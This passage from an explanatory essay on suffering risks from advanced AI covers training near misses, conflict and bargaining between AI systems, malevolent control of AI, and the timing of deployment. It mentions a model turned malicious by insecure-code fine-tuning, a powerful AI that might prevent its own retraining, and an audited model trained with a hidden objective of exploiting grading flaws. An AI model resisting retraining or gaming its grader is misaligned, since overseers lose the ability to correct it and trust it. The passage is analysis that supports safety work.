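Small near misses have already happened. The OpenAI bug that rewarded a language model for the text people rated worst ran overnight, and the researchers noticed only when training had finished. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could undo this kind of damage. But they could retrain the model whenever they liked, and a system powerful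 enough to cause an s-risk might prevent retraining.

DiGiovanni points out that other well-meant work can make near misses worse. If campaigners persuade developers to make AI care about more kinds of beings, a faulty AI could hurt more kinds.

#### Conflict between AI systems

Two AI systems might cause terrible suffering even if neither aims to, much as countries do in wars. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of a resource, and one has learned to reject any share below 50 as unfair, while the other rejects any share below 60. Each standard might be reasonable, but no division meets both, which could lead to conflict. DiGiovanni describes research on bargaining methods that would work for AIs with different ideas of fairness. He also describes research on ways for AIs to prove to each other what they know, since wars often start because each side misjudges the other. Developers could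 also agree on common standards so that systems trained by different companies don't clash.

An AI with nothing to lose is especially dangerous in such a dispute. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips would consider an empty universe and a human utopia almost equally worthless, so it might bargain very recklessly.

One proposed safeguard against threats is called a surrogate goal. Suppose an enemy might threaten to torture simulated people unless an AI gives up resources. Before any threat is made, the AI's designers could train it to give the destruction of some worthless object exactly as much weight as the torture. The enemy could then get just as much by threatening the object, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the AI gives in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one, because otherwise the enemy will go back to threatening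 torture. It also fails against an enemy who enjoys cruelty.

Much of this work consists of mathematical results about idealised agents, but some experiments have tested simpler kinds of cooperation. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of AI agents share a resource, such as a lake of fish, that collapsed if they took too much. Most models destroyed it, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now long out of date, and sharing a resource is much easier than resisting extortion. Still, a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group.

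#### Malevolent people in command

DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to go together. People who enjoy causing harm may therefore be unusually good at gaining power. AI companies can make it harder for them to do so by protecting their models from theft and by making sure no single person, including the chief executive, can change or command a powerful model alone. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann have suggested developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits. Such tests might help a company choose its leaders, but a dictator would be unlikely to agree to take one.

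A founder might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of auditors to work out what it was. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. The objective was to exploit flaws in how the model was graded. A founder might hide a loyalty better, but the result suggests that outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

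All of these checks have to be in place before someone takes control, because afterwards the security that protects the AI from theft would also keep out anyone trying to stop its owner.

### Pain relief before longevity, or alongside it

If researchers learned to treat chronic pain and depression before they cured ageing, fewer people would face centuries of either. But if they delayed the cure for ageing until they could relieve nerve pain, people who already have nerve pain might die before either treatment arrived.

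Suppose a year is worth −0.5 to her with the pain and +0.9 without it. The cure for ageing arrives now and gives her 1,400 years, and relief for the pain arrives either in 30 years or never. If relief arrives, the rest of her life is worth +1,218. If it never does and she can't choose to die, the total is −700. If she refuses the cure, she has 25 bad years, worth −12.5. Taking the cure then has the higher expected value only if relief has at least a 36% chance of arriving. But if she can choose to die and would do so after 50 years without relief, the worst total is −25 and a chance of about 1% is enough, so having that choice matters more for her than the order of the discoveries.

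The order of medical research matters more when an illness takes away a person's ability to choose to die, as severe dementia does. Research on the brain should therefore come before research on the rest of the body, or at least keep pace with it. Depression also deserves priority, because it can distort that choice.

If AI makes new drugs cheap to design, clinical trials will be the bottleneck, and whoever pays for the trials will largely decide which drugs are tested first. Governments could fund trials of treatments for pain and depression, and regulators could require trials of anti-ageing drugs to report pain, mood and memory as well as deaths.

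Better medicine does little for a captive, since a captor can withhold it. David Pearce's plan to remove the capacity for suffering would protect captives more, because the change would be in their own bodies. But a captor with similar technology might be able to reverse it.

### When to deploy AI

The four positions disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence, mainly because they count different things as the cost of waiting.

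| Position | Main cost of delay | What a pause should achieve | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept extinction risk for longer lives | People now alive die before the launch | Study the nearly finished system and make it safer | Usually months or a few years |
| Avoid traps | The same deaths, though people lose less if survival may go badly | Also secure exit rights and limits on power | Longer, if waiting makes traps less likely |
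| Put s-risks first | Suffering that AI could have relieved sooner | Prevent near misses, conflict and malevolent control | Until those dangers are much smaller |
| Put survival first | Very little compared with extinction | Reduce any existential risk | Decades or more, if the pause itself is safe |

Even people who care only about their own future should be willing to wait for protection against prolonged suffering. Suppose launching transformative AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of trapping people in suffering for 1,400 years, with each of those years cancelling out ten good ones. It would be worth waiting up to about 2.8 years for a pause that halved the chance of being trapped and left the extinction risk unchanged, but not worth waiting at all if the pause only postponed the same risks.

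None of the four positions supports a race. DiGiovanni notes that racing developers have little reason to fund measures that, like most safeguards against s-risks, prevent unlikely disasters without improving a product's everyday performance. Racing also leaves less time for ordinary safety work. Even Bostrom would slow down once researchers can study the system.

All four can also support releasing AI in stages. Developers could first use weaker systems to look for treatments for pain, depression and ageing, and hand over control of armies and police last, if at all. A mistake with a drug can be terrible, but doctors can usually stop prescribing it.

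People who put survival first and people concerned only with suffering would also disagree about how a pause should end. Bostrom fears that a pause could become a permanent ban. Many in the first group would also see that as a catastrophe, since it could prevent most of what humanity might achieve, but someone concerned only with suffering might be content with it. The two groups might also disagree about enforcement. A government strong enough to stop every AI project in the world might prevent extinction, but it could also become the kind of ruler that people worried about traps most want to avoid.
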